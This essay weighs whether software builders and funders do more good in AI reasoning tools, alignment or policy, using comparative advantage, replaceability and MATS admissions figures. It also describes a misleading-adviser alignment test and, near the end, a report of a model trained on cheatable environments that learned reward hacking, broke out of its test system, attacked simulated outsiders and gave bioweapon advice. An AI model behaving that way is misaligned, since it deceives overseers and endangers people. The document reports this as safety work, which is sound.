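# Where product builders and funders do most good: AI reasoning tools, alignment or policy

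## The claim that builders belong in reasoning tools

Reasoning tools are AI products that help users find out what is true or decide well, such as fact-checkers, forecasting systems and research assistants. Advocates often call the field "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how people come to know things. The field is young and small, and it draws on the same worried people and donors as two more established efforts to reduce the dangers of advanced AI: technical research into making AI systems do what people intend, and work on the laws and institutions that govern AI. Some people think software engineers, designers, product managers and certain funders should choose reasoning tools over both because they are better suited to that work.

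Suppose a product designer has spent her career on the screens of a travel-booking site. She has read enough about AI to fear a catastrophe and wants to change jobs, but she has no training in machine learning (the methods by which developers produce AI systems from data). There are openings in reasoning tools, alignment and policy. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered "researchers and builders" a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 to spend twelve weeks planning and prototyping reasoning tools, ending with a presentation to possible funders. For alignment and policy, she could consult *Tech and Innovation Fellowships* (2026), a list from Harvard's careers service. It includes a three-month fellowship in Washington for people who want a career in AI policy, and a programme at the AI developer Anthropic that funds and mentors promising technical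 people "regardless of previous experience", though it is unclear whether a designer would count as technical.

### What the work consists of

A product builder is an engineer, designer, product manager or founder whose main skill is making software people use. The term comes from Ought, the organisation that developed Elicit, an app for working through research papers. In 2022 Ought wrote a recruiting essay for product builders and told readers in operations, HR and finance that it was not for them. Builders spend much of their day choosing between two things that users want. Ought's product managers regularly had to decide whether Elicit should give a terse answer, which saves time, or show how it reached the answer, which gives the user some reason to trust it. A builder can make that decision well without training models, though it helps to know what models tend to get wrong.

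One reasoning tool that a designer could easily picture is "community notes for everything", a design sketch in *AI tools for collective epistemics* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. Readers would see a corrective note beside misleading content anywhere on the internet, not only on the few sites that already have such notes.

Alignment work is technical work to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to test whether they do. Lukas Finnveden describes one such test in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). One team tries to make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it can, and the experimenters watch whether the people taking its advice notice. If they don't notice, developers should assume that an AI with aims of its own could fool people in the same way.

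Policy work deals with the laws, standards, agreements and public institutions that govern AI. *Project ideas*, Finnveden's earlier list of things he thought worth doing, suggests a rule requiring chatbots paid for by political campaigns to cite a source for each claim, or at least keep their positions consistent across voters. Someone has to draft that rule, persuade legislators to pass it and work out how to enforce it.

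These kinds of work overlap. Finnveden proposes the misleading-adviser test as a step toward forecasting systems that people can trust, so the same experiment serves both reasoning tools and alignment research. He also suggests a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to advise on policy, which would be both a public institution and a reasoning tool. Most cases can be sorted by purpose. Work meant to create a product that improves its users' judgement belongs to reasoning tools, while work meant to learn whether an AI system does what people intended is alignment work, even when the experiment needs a good interface.

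### The argument in five steps

With those terms in place, the case for sending the designer to reasoning tools goes like this:

1. Product builders are good at making software that people use.
2. Reasoning tools lack that skill.
3. The same builders would add little to alignment or policy work.
4. Reasoning tools matter enough to be worth their careers.
5. So product builders who want to reduce the risks from AI should work on reasoning tools.

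The first two steps imply that the designer has an advantage in building reasoning tools, and the fourth implies that this advantage is valuable. The third step is needed to show that reasoning tools are her best option, because without it she might be excellent at building them and still do more good in policy. The words "little" and "enough" also depend on a comparison between fields. Someone who would add only a little to alignment work should still choose it if that little is worth a great deal of reasoning-tool work.

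The argument for funders is the same, with money in place of skill. Some funders, such as investors and founders who have made money in software, know how to pick and support a young product. They would add little to alignment or policy, but reasoning tools lack that kind of backing. The tools matter enough to be worth funding, so these funders should pay for them.

Funders already put modest amounts into reasoning tools. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning* invited applications for $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years, covering forecasting models, research into when AI systems support sound reasoning, and tools such as fact-checkers and argument analysers. The third step looks weaker for funders than for builders, though. A designer can't simply decide to be good at drafting statutes, but a funder can easily give the money for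 a fact-checker to an alignment laboratory instead. A funder's advantage in reasoning tools would therefore have to come from judgement or contacts.

### Who has argued for which step

Ought, Finnveden, Forethought and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours each defend part of this argument. None of them lays out the whole of it.

Ought's essay is the fullest defence of the builders' skill. It starts from an earlier post in which Andy Jones argued that AI safety needs great engineers, including ones without deep knowledge of machine learning, and extends his argument to product builders. According to the essay, academics and research laboratories had once done most technical safety work, but researchers now had concrete ideas for safer AI and needed teams to build real systems, try them in the world and collect data. This supports the first step but weakens the third, since Ought was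 recruiting builders *into* AI safety. The essay states that "interface design is an alignment problem", and a more neglected one than other areas of safety research. Its examples all came from Ought's own projects, so they show that Ought had such work to offer in 2022 but are little evidence of how many other organisations did.

Two more recent publications also point to the shortage in the second step. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025) counts only a handful of projects building such tools, and it lists work for people like the designer: making demos, designing interfaces that appeal to decision makers, and studying what users need. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) says the quality of the underlying models was the main limit on reasoning tools two years earlier, but judges that by 2026 the larger limit was a lack of serious development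 effort. Forethought was fairly confident that several applications could already be very useful if somebody built them. However, development effort includes much besides design, and Forethought expects AI systems to do more and more of it.

Forethought published its series of design sketches partly to encourage "builders and makers" to take the ideas further. In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, Benjamin Todd addresses founders with an idea he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. His argument is based on AI progress rather than design talent. He says an organisation of this kind improves as AI does, so it becomes more able to help when help is most urgent.

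Most of the writing concerns the fourth step, importance. Finnveden argues that very few powerful people want AI to seize control or humanity to die out, so if either happens, the most likely cause is misjudgement, or what he calls "unforced errors". He estimates that his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. Tools that improve beliefs would therefore help prevent catastrophe. But his estimate assumes that people will have those beliefs. How far a fact-checker would move people towards them is unknown, and it would help only if the people making the decisions used it and believed it.

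One objection is that companies will build these tools anyway for profit. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes much of this, saying that extra effort might bring forward the most commercially obvious applications by only weeks or months, and less profitable ones by many months or even years. But it argues that a short lead can be enough when AI is improving quickly, because it may decide whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it answers. 80,000 Hours points out that traders will pay for financial forecasts, while far fewer customers will pay for tools that help people reason about ethics. Finnveden, who is warier, tells readers to "avoid building stuff that others will build better" and expects much work that improves AI reasoning in the short run not to matter after a couple of years.

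Another doubt is whether the tools can do the job at all. Forethought's *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* argues for early work because of feedback loops, in which people with good tools recognise and choose better ones, while people with bad tools lose the ability to tell the difference. One reader commented that AI has improved greatly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but hardly at all in judging whether a paper in an unfamiliar field is reasonable. If so, the tools will lag in the areas where societies most need better judgement. This is one person's experience, not a measurement, but Forethought also says that some kinds of reasoning, such as clarifying a concept, offer no reliable signal of success to train on.

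Almost nobody defends the third step. The nearest thing to a defence is a passage in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that compares three ways of reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The authors think that work on helpful AI applications will often have more leverage than direct technical work, because it can steer much more AI labour and few people have explored it. They also think many people can contribute to it in parallel, whereas in politics they would be "jostling for position around a small number of important levers". The authors therefore want a large share of the people who work on existential risk to move to AI applications.

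The argument doesn't depend on personal fit, meaning how well a given person would do in a given kind of work. If the passage is right, a machine-learning researcher has nearly as much reason to move as the designer does. The passage also covers more than reasoning tools. Forethought's applications include automating alignment research and software for negotiating and verifying treaties, so someone who followed the advice exactly could end up doing alignment work.

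Finnveden likewise argues for the tools in general. Only 80,000 Hours discusses fit, saying that the path could be very impactful "for the right person". But the traits it names are comfort with ambiguity, an entrepreneurial bent and strong judgement about which projects to pursue. A lawyer may have all of these when a superb interface designer has none. These traits matter partly because the field has few ready-made jobs, so a newcomer may have to start a project before she can design anything for it.

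### The charge of convenience

The opposing objection is that the argument assumes reasoning tools are important and then presents a preference as a duty. The designer liked designing before she worried about AI, and the five steps conclude that the world needs her to keep designing. She would have welcomed that conclusion whether or not it was true, so there is reason to check the steps she was least inclined to question. Those are the third, which lets her skip the harder retraining, and the fourth, where the evidence so far is mostly plausible reasoning by people who already favour the field. The objection does not refute the argument by itself. People tend to enjoy what they do well, so her liking for the work is some evidence that she would be good at it. But that supports only the first step, not the conclusion that she ought to do this work and leave alignment to others. She cannot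 rely on 80,000 Hours for the rest of the argument, because it labels the area "sometimes recommended" and tells readers that they might do even more good on one of its top-priority problems.

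## How to compare one person's options

The designer had least reason to question her third step, that she would add little to alignment or policy work. To check it, she has to estimate what she would produce in each kind of work, what that output is worth, and how much of it somebody else would have produced without her. Economists have studied the first two questions since the early nineteenth century, as they apply to countries and wage-earners. Philosophers and careers advisers have studied the third question for people who choose jobs to do good.

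### Ricardo's two countries

David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), explained why a country might import something it could make with less labour at home. In his example, England needs 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal therefore has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning that it needs less labour than England to make each.

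Its reason is that the 90 men who make Portugal's cloth could instead make one and an eighth times that quantity of wine. Economists now call this loss the opportunity cost of the cloth, meaning the value of the best thing the same labour would otherwise have done. England gives up only five-sixths of the quantity of wine for the same cloth. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, because it gives up less other valuable work than Portugal does to make it, and Portugal has a comparative advantage in wine. If England makes the cloth for both countries and Portugal makes the wine, England uses 200 men instead of 220, Portugal uses 160 instead of 170, and they still have as much of both goods as before.

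According to *Trade Specialisation and Changing Patterns of Comparative Advantages in Manufactured Goods*, Robert Torrens saw this shortly before Ricardo, arguing in 1815 that England could gain by importing Polish corn even if English farms grew corn more efficiently. But a footnote by Ricardo is closer to the designer's situation because it concerns two people. One man is better than another by a third at making shoes and by a fifth at making hats. Ricardo concludes that both do better if the stronger man makes only shoes and the weaker man makes only hats. The weaker man has a comparative advantage in hats, even though he is worse at making them, because he is less far behind in hats than in shoes.

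### The designer and the researcher

Suppose the designer has a friend who does machine-learning research and is also deciding what to do next year. The numbers here are invented, and a unit is a fixed amount of useful work of one kind, whoever does it. In a year, the researcher could do 12 units of work on reasoning tools or 12 on alignment. The designer could do 10 on tools or 2 on alignment.

The researcher has the absolute advantage in both. But he gives up only one unit of tool work for each unit of alignment work, while she gives up five. He therefore has the comparative advantage in alignment, and she has it in tools.

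A person's comparative advantage, in Ricardo's sense, depends on someone else's abilities as well as her own, so it can change with the person she is compared to. People often use the term loosely to mean "what I am best at", which would give the designer the right answer here only by luck. Suppose a second designer could do 10 units of work on tools or 1 on alignment. The first designer is still better at tools than at alignment, but she gives up 5 units of tool work for each unit of alignment work, while the second gives up 10. If one of them has to take an alignment job, it should be the first designer.

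Another problem with the loose meaning is that it compares units of different kinds of work, which aren't on the same scale. If she could do either 2 units of alignment work or 10 units of reasoning-tool work in a year, the alignment work might still be worth more. To find out, she needs a value ratio, which is the number of units of reasoning-tool work that one extra unit of alignment or policy work is worth.

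### Who should do it, and whether anyone should

If a unit of alignment work is worth 3 units of tool work, the designer's year in alignment is worth 6 and her year on tools is worth 10, so she should build tools. If a unit of alignment work is worth 6 units of tool work, her year in alignment is worth 12, so she should do alignment work instead. Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases, because neither her abilities nor the researcher's have changed. The table shows the two friends' combined result in units of tool work.

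| Designer works on | Researcher works on | Tool units | Alignment units | Total at a value ratio of 3 | Total at a value ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Alignment | 10 | 12 | 46 | 82 |
| Alignment | Alignment | 0 | 14 | 42 | 84 |
| Alignment | Tools | 12 | 2 | 18 | 24 |
| Tools | Tools | 22 | 0 | 22 | 22 |

If exactly one of the two friends builds tools, it should be the designer, unless a unit of alignment work is worth less than a fifth of a unit of tool work. She can learn only this from comparative advantage, not whether anyone should build tools. That depends on the value of a unit of alignment work relative to a unit of tool work. They should split the work only if this ratio is between 1 and 5, which are the friends' own rates of exchange between the two kinds of work. Above 5 they should both do alignment work, and below 1 they should both build tools.

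Once the designer knows the value ratio, she can ignore the researcher and check whether 2 times the ratio is more than 10. His abilities matter to her only when her best choice depends on what he does. This happens when the number of places is fixed, such as one vacancy at a laboratory and one on a tool team, or when additional work of the same kind adds less and less value, so the tenth fact-checker adds less than the first.

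The claim that builders have a skill that reasoning-tool projects lack shows at most who should do the work if it gets done. To show that a designer should choose this work over their other options, advocates need at least a rough value ratio. Finnveden's estimate of how much accurate beliefs would change the risk of a takeover doesn't supply one, because he doesn't estimate how much of that improvement a year of design work would produce.

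The designer's own figures can change too. Ricardo pointed out that if England found a good enough new process for making wine, it would stop importing wine from Portugal. Similarly, her 2 units would rise if she trained in machine learning, and AI systems that write software may change her 10. Practice can also change her figures. David Autor's lecture slides, *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* (2026), present Chandra and Staiger's explanation of why American regions differ so much in how often they operate on heart-attack patients. In their model, a region that operates more often gets better at operating, which gives it a reason to keep doing so. The designer's skill with interfaces probably developed in a similar way. Comparing next year's output therefore favours whatever she did last year, so if she expects to work for another twenty years, she should compare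 careers instead.

### What wages do, and why charity lacks it

In 1951 the British economist A. D. Roy applied the idea of comparative advantage to workers choosing an occupation. Autor credits him with the first formal account of it for labour instead of trade. Roy's workers can hunt or fish but can't do both at once, and each chooses whichever pays more. A worker makes the choice by comparing two ratios. He fishes if

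his fishing skill ÷ his hunting skill ≥ the pay for a unit of hunting skill ÷ the pay for a unit of fishing skill.

The best fisherman in the country will hunt if he is a good enough hunter and game fetches a high enough price, because his rank among fishermen isn't part of the comparison.

The designer could use the same rule. If employers paid 1 for a unit of tool work and 6 for a unit of alignment work, she could earn 10 in tools or 12 in alignment, so she would choose alignment. She would be using the wage ratio in place of the value ratio. If every job paid exactly what its output was worth to the world, she could take the best-paid one without knowing anything about the researcher or the dangers of AI.

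Roy's model also shows why averages can mislead. Hotz (2011) explains in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* that economists once assumed they could find what a fisherman would gain by hunting if they subtracted the average fisherman's earnings from the average hunter's. This fails because the hunters chose to hunt, many of them because they were good at it. The designer would make the same mistake if she expected to achieve as much as the typical alignment researcher, and so would an alignment researcher who looked at successful apps and concluded that he should design one.

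Letting workers choose their own occupations can also make earnings more equal than assigning them to jobs at random would. Heckman and Honoré (1990) show this for Roy's original model in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*. The result depends on an assumption about how skills vary across the population, and it concerns earnings, which may be quite different from the good that workers do.

Pay can easily be a poor measure of how much good a job does. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) imagines a graduate called Sophie whose best-paid option is engineering for a petrochemical company that adds to climate change. He uses the case for a different purpose, but it also shows that her pay can be high while her product harms people who have no part in setting that pay. Charitable work usually has the reverse problem, because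 the people who would benefit from a safer AI system or a better-informed electorate mostly don't pay the person who produced it. A donor or foundation pays her from a budget it has already divided between causes. Her salary depends on that budget and on what she could earn elsewhere, so she can't use it to work out what her output is worth.

The lack of prices is a serious gap, because prices save people from having to know very much. Ricardo's merchant buys cloth where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive, without comparing the labour of England and Portugal. Together, merchants like him bring about the efficient division of work. The designer has to estimate the value ratio herself, and nothing corrects her if she is wrong. A hunter who overrates his hunting comes home with little to eat, but a designer who overrates her fact-checker may work on it for years without finding out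 that it persuaded nobody.

One reply is that people who share an aim can coordinate by talking, which can do some of what prices do in markets. The two friends could agree on a value ratio of 3, tell each other honestly what they could do, and settle on the arrangement worth 46. In a larger group, employers could announce which posts they can't fill, and funders could say which skills their projects lack. Someone in the designer's position would then decide as a member of a team, asking where the team is short of people or skills rather than where she would excel.

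Coordination works only if people roughly agree on what each kind of work is worth, and the dispute over reasoning tools is largely about that. It also relies on people's estimates of their own abilities, and someone who enjoys design has a reason to put her alignment figure at 2 when it might be 4. At a value ratio of 3, that difference would reverse the answer, since 4 units of alignment would be worth 12. If the whole group adopts the wrong value ratio, everyone errs in the same direction, whereas people who decided independently would at least make different mistakes.

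### What would happen without her

So far the designer has counted everything she produces as her contribution. But if she turns down an alignment post, the laboratory may hire someone else. Replaceability is how much of a person's contribution whoever took their place would have made.

MacAskill gives the standard illustration. Sophie could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she doesn't take this one, another applicant will, and might save nine. The difference Sophie makes is then one life a week. In general,

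net contribution = value per unit × (own output − replacement's output).

Suppose the value ratio is 6, at which the designer seemed to belong in alignment, and four jobs are open to her. The first is an alignment post that another candidate would otherwise fill, doing 1.8 units a year. The second is an alignment post that would otherwise stay empty. The third is building a tool that a company will release anyway, three months after she would. The company's version would cover nine months of the first year, so it replaces 7.5 of her 10 units. The fourth is building a tool that nobody else plans to build.

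| Job | Value per unit | Her output | Replacement's output | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment post with another candidate | 6 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Alignment post that would stay empty | 6 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Tool a company would release three months later | 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Tool nobody else would build | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Her abilities are the same in every row, so the two alignment posts differ tenfold only because one has another candidate. The value ratio at which she should switch also depends on what would happen without her. Between the empty alignment post and the tool a company would release anyway, she should prefer alignment whenever the ratio is above 1.25. Between the post with another candidate and the tool nobody else would build, she should prefer alignment only when the ratio is above 50. She could learn more from one honest conversation with the person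 hiring than from months of arguing about whether the ratio is 3 or 6. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) recommends something close to this, asking a potential employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

The quarter-year credit for the company's tool is crude. It rests on the assumptions that the company's version is as good as hers, that a month's use is worth the same whenever it comes, and that her lead is worth nothing once the company has caught up. Forethought argues that a short lead may be enough when AI is improving quickly, which implies that some months are worth much more than others. If that is true of her tool, 2.5 is too low.

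The formula also leaves out what the other candidate does after losing the job. MacAskill notes that replacement can be considerably more complicated than his example, but he leaves the complications aside because they don't affect his philosophical point. They do affect the designer's total. Suppose the rejected candidate builds a tool worth 4 units that would not otherwise exist. By taking the alignment post, the designer has then brought about 5.2 units, her own 1.2 plus those 4. *There are at least four ways of thinking about replaceability*, a forum post, calls the full version of this sum the "God view". On this view, a person's impact is everything of value in the world where she acts, minus everything of value in the world where she doesn't. The post assumes for the sake of argument that this measure is correct and judges simpler methods against it.

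The simplest method compares a person with the one applicant who would get the job instead, as MacAskill does with Sophie. But the runner-up usually has another job to go to, which is left vacant if he takes this one. Benjamin Todd called this chain of moves the "Iteration Effect", and his *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) used it to criticise the one-replacement analysis. Suppose there are three alignment posts and four candidates, who would do 12, 6, 3 and 2 units a year in any of them. If the best candidate joins, the three who get posts produce 21 units. If he goes elsewhere, the other three produce 11. He therefore adds 10 units, not the 6 found by comparing him with the runner-up. His actual replacement is the candidate who would do 2 units, who gets a post only if he stays out. The forum post describes such a "replacement-level" person as barely talented enough to enter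 the field.

The post firmly rejects the one-replacement method but expresses much less confidence that the error matters in practice. It gives only a 20% credence to the claim that such simple methods lead people into seriously and avoidably wrong career decisions at least a tenth of the time. That is a personal estimate and shouldn't be given much weight, but it is a reason not to treat the designer's table as more precise than it is.

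80,000 Hours helped to popularise replaceability but had grown wary of it by 2015. It advised readers to be suspicious when someone uses the idea to show that a job would do little good, and said that such a conclusion needs a detailed analysis like the one it had done for doctors. For everyday decisions it suggested asking whether the organisation does valuable work and whether the person fits the post, reasoning that someone with a good fit is probably not especially replaceable. That is sensible where many people apply for each job, since a good candidate is then likely to be well ahead of the next one. In the designer's table, however, it would steer her away from her best option, the empty alignment post, because she fits it badly, even though nobody else would fill it. Estimating how often such posts exist requires knowing who applies for alignment jobs and whom the laboratories turn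 down.

MacAskill drew a more radical conclusion from replaceability, that people like Sophie should usually take a well-paid job and give much of the money away. Someone else would do her charity work if she didn't, but whoever replaced her in the lucrative career would probably donate very little. He guesses that a typical graduate could pay for two charity workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she did in a charity job would have happened anyway. Two times ten, divided by a half, makes her donations 40 times as valuable as her labour. The figure depends on those guesses, and the replaceability part also depends on charity jobs being competitive. Still, the designer should count this option too, because her opportunity cost is the value of her best alternative, which might be to stay at the travel site and pay somebody else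 to do alignment work.

### If a few people do most of the work

Sophie would save ten lives and her replacement nine. If applicants always differed that little, almost everyone would be replaceable, and it would hardly matter which cause a person chose as long as the posts were filled. The choice matters more when performance is very unequal, as it was among the four alignment candidates. The best candidate would do 12 units of work and his replacement 2, so he added 10. The candidate who would do 3 units added only 1, because the same replacement would have done 2. Replaceability therefore takes away two-thirds of the ordinary candidate's contribution but only a sixth of the best candidate's.

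Comparative advantage depends on ratios, so being more productive at both kinds of work doesn't change it. The designer's friend could do 120 units of either kind of work, and a researcher ten times as productive would still give up one unit of tools for each unit of alignment. But the researcher's wrong choice would matter far more. At a value ratio of 3, a designer who moves from alignment to tools gains 4 units, if nobody would have replaced her in either job. The friend would lose 24 units by making the same move, enough to cancel the gain from six designers, and the researcher would lose 240, enough to cancel the gain from sixty. An essay that persuades a few dozen designers to build reasoning tools could therefore do harm overall if it also persuaded one researcher this productive.

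The designer may not know how good she would be at alignment work, and her 2 units a year might be an average over very different possibilities. Suppose she has a 90% chance of doing half a unit a year and a 10% chance of doing 15.5. The average is still 2, and at a value ratio of 3 she should still build tools if she has to choose permanently. But if she can try alignment for a year and then decide, she should. During the trial year her work is worth 6 on average instead of 10, a loss of 4. In each later year she gains 3.65 on average, because there is a 10% chance that she stays in alignment and produces work worth 46.5 instead of 10. She therefore makes up the loss in a little over a year after the trial.

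This depends heavily on her chance being one in ten. If it were one in a hundred, the year's trial would lose about 8 units, which would take about twenty-two years to make up. A designer with no training in machine learning might reasonably think her chance is closer to one in a hundred, and after a year she might still not know whether she was any good. Her 10 units for tool work could also be an average of several products that nobody opens and one that a great many people rely on. In that case she has a reason to try tools early too, and perhaps first, since the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship would have paid her to find out in twelve weeks.

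## What builders could do in alignment and policy

The designer's 2 units of alignment work a year are an invented figure. A real estimate would depend on whether she could get an alignment job and whether it would use what she already knows. The most detailed evidence on getting into the field comes from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety research with mentors for ten to twelve weeks. It mainly trains researchers, so its admissions probably make alignment look more closed to builders than it is. Still, many people have entered the field through MATS, which has supported over 500 people since late 2021 and says that about 80% of its former fellows now work in AI safety or security.

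### Getting in

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, according to a comment by its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. By summer 2025, he wrote, the rate had fallen to 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives figures for summer 2026. It is one of a set of unsigned analyses hosted outside MATS's own website, so it may not be official. Of 2,203 applicants, 126 (5.7%) received offers. This rate is probably most comparable to the 7%, since both figures seem to leave out people who abandoned their applications. Applicants could choose several research tracks, and an offer counts in every track its holder had chosen, so the rows below overlap.

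| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share receiving an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

The infrastructure and policy tracks had the lowest acceptance rates, though a product engineer might expect infrastructure to be the easiest to enter, and a builder without technical research experience might expect the same of policy.

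The marking scheme for empirical research shows why builders would struggle there. A language model graded each applicant's materials, with research skills making up half the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Technical execution was split between machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%), so software engineering was worth about a tenth of the total. An engineer with full marks for software and soft skills, and none for anything else, would have scored about a quarter of the maximum. Interface design and product judgement were not marked separately.

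MATS also let 14 people through to the final stage because they had scored in the top tenth on a coding test, although their overall scores were too low. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors thought 5 of them good enough to rank, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had got through in the ordinary way. With so few people, the true share of such coders whom mentors would rank could be anywhere from 16% to 61%.

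In three of the earlier cohorts covered by the overview of the MATS analyses, the coding test predicted admission but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work. One reason may be that most admitted fellows had high coding scores, so the scores varied too little to show a relationship. Either way, a product engineer who passes the test learns something about her chance of admission but very little about whether she would be a good researcher.

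MATS says it welcomes technical applicants with no machine-learning experience. It asked them to show strong reasoning and research potential instead in its call for the autumn 2026 cohort. It lists mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies among the backgrounds of many successful fellows. A designer without a record of analytical work would find this less encouraging than a physicist would. Depending on the mentor, she might also face interviews and tests of research ability, and MATS says one such test takes about twelve hours.

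Competition also affects what she would add if she did get in. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people, and MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. If the designer had taken the last place, she would have kept out somebody on that list, so her net contribution might have been close to zero or even negative.

### Why employers still report a shortage

Leaders of AI safety organisations who met in early 2026 broadly agreed that a lack of talent, rather than money, was holding the field back. Yet one programme rejects about 94% of its applicants, which at first seems to contradict this.

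MATS offered an explanation after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. Organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, so they hired very few juniors and chose them extremely carefully. As a hypothetical example, a laboratory with two senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors will hire six juniors whether 60 or 600 people apply. A third senior researcher would let it hire three more. MATS added that AI automation was making the problem worse by raising what employers expect of human recruits.

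These were impressions from interviews, not a count of vacancies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work, so the evidence on policy is weaker.

Figures from MATS also complicate it. Kidd wrote that the number of people applying to be MATS mentors was growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing by a factor of only 1.25. He concluded that the field mainly lacked training programmes and people to found organisations. In an earlier winter cohort, according to MATS, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows when the programme expected to take 80. On these figures, there was no lack of people offering to supervise. The two accounts are compatible if mentoring a fellow for a few months is much less demanding than managing an employee for years. But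 they may also mean that some of what employers call a shortage of talent is a shortage of places to train it.

The number of places is growing more slowly than demand. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* puts applications at 1,454 two cohorts before summer 2026. The summer 2026 cohort drew 2,210, including a few duplicates. Over roughly the same year, the number of fellows rose from 98 to 120, according to MATS's pages for *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. Applications rose by about half, while places rose by less than a quarter. MATS has since moved from two cohorts a year to three, which should help, though its fellows will still need employers afterwards.

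Builders considering alignment work most need to know which kinds of experienced people are missing. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS report based on 31 interviews, sorts people in alignment research into three types. Connectors bring ideas together to open new lines of research. Iterators run experiments within an existing line and have a good sense of which to try next. Amplifiers manage and support other people's research, and know enough about it to be useful. According to MATS, organisations with fewer than ten staff and the safety teams of large AI developers most wanted iterators, while organisations with ten to thirty staff most wanted amplifiers.

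That was two years ago, but Kidd repeated the last point in a later interview with Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*. Kidd compared amplifiers to technical programme managers, who keep engineering projects moving at software companies without writing most of the code. He said most of the research managers at MATS had done academic research, but a few had been product managers. The managers check in with fellows, help them when a project is stuck and comment on their plans. If this lets each senior researcher take on more juniors, a good manager can relieve the shortage without being a senior researcher.

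The job requires technical knowledge. Kidd said that someone who manages software engineers without knowing how to code will "have a bad time", and thought that technical skills were harder to pick up at work than operational ones. A product manager who once wrote software and can follow a machine-learning paper could plausibly move into this work, but one whose experience is mostly in pricing and market research would have much more to learn.

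*The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, 2026) is more encouraging. It argues that people neglect operations and management because they seem less exciting than research, and that readers needn't be a perfect fit to make a big difference where organisations struggle to hire. Yet Kidd says MATS hired only 2 to 3% of applicants for its own operations jobs. He distinguishes these jobs from amplifier roles, which need more technical knowledge, so both claims may be right. The designer could easily read that management is neglected, apply for an operations job and find herself among dozens of applicants.

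Experience elsewhere doesn't guarantee an easy move either. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, policy and consulting. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. The group is small, and people who moved easily may have had less reason to talk about it. But employers who say they need experienced people may mean people with experience in AI safety.

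### Software that keeps models honest

Alignment also depends on a great deal of ordinary software, which builders can make without doing or managing research. The clearest account of this is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published after its models broke into real computer systems during security tests.

Developers train many of their models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in simulated settings called environments, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can learn to exploit faults in the program to score highly without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. It had also accidentally been training some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries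 to avoid in case they learn to hide what they are thinking. Anthropic traced the accident to misconfigured software and other problems to "messy code accumulating over time".

In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the system so that every environment had to meet a common specification, and the environments' owners tested and repaired them. During the freeze it found faults, including broken tasks and chances to cheat, in over 10% of the environments then in use.

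To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which it knew models could cheat. It then tested the model in simulated versions of recent security incidents. The model tended to break out of its closed test system and attack simulated outsiders, and to please a grader, it was willing to give advice on building a biological weapon. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as bad. Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their faults, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few bad environments do among thousands of good ones. It does suggest that a badly written scoring program can make a model dangerous. An engineer who fixes such a program is therefore doing alignment work, even if they have never trained a model.

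Some of the remaining problems look suited to a designer. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person decides whether each warning is right. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Whether a tired reviewer dismisses a correct warning depends partly on how the screen presents the evidence and how many false warnings came before it. The travel-site designer has spent years on similar questions about what people notice and what they click past. The same skill would help with Anthropic's system that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

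Anthropic's stated remedies, however, are stricter rules for dismissing a warning and closer work with the people who own the environments. It doesn't mention redesigning the screens or say that it wants designers. There is good reason to think a designer could help with this work, but little evidence, apart from Ought's account of its own projects, that anyone is looking for one.

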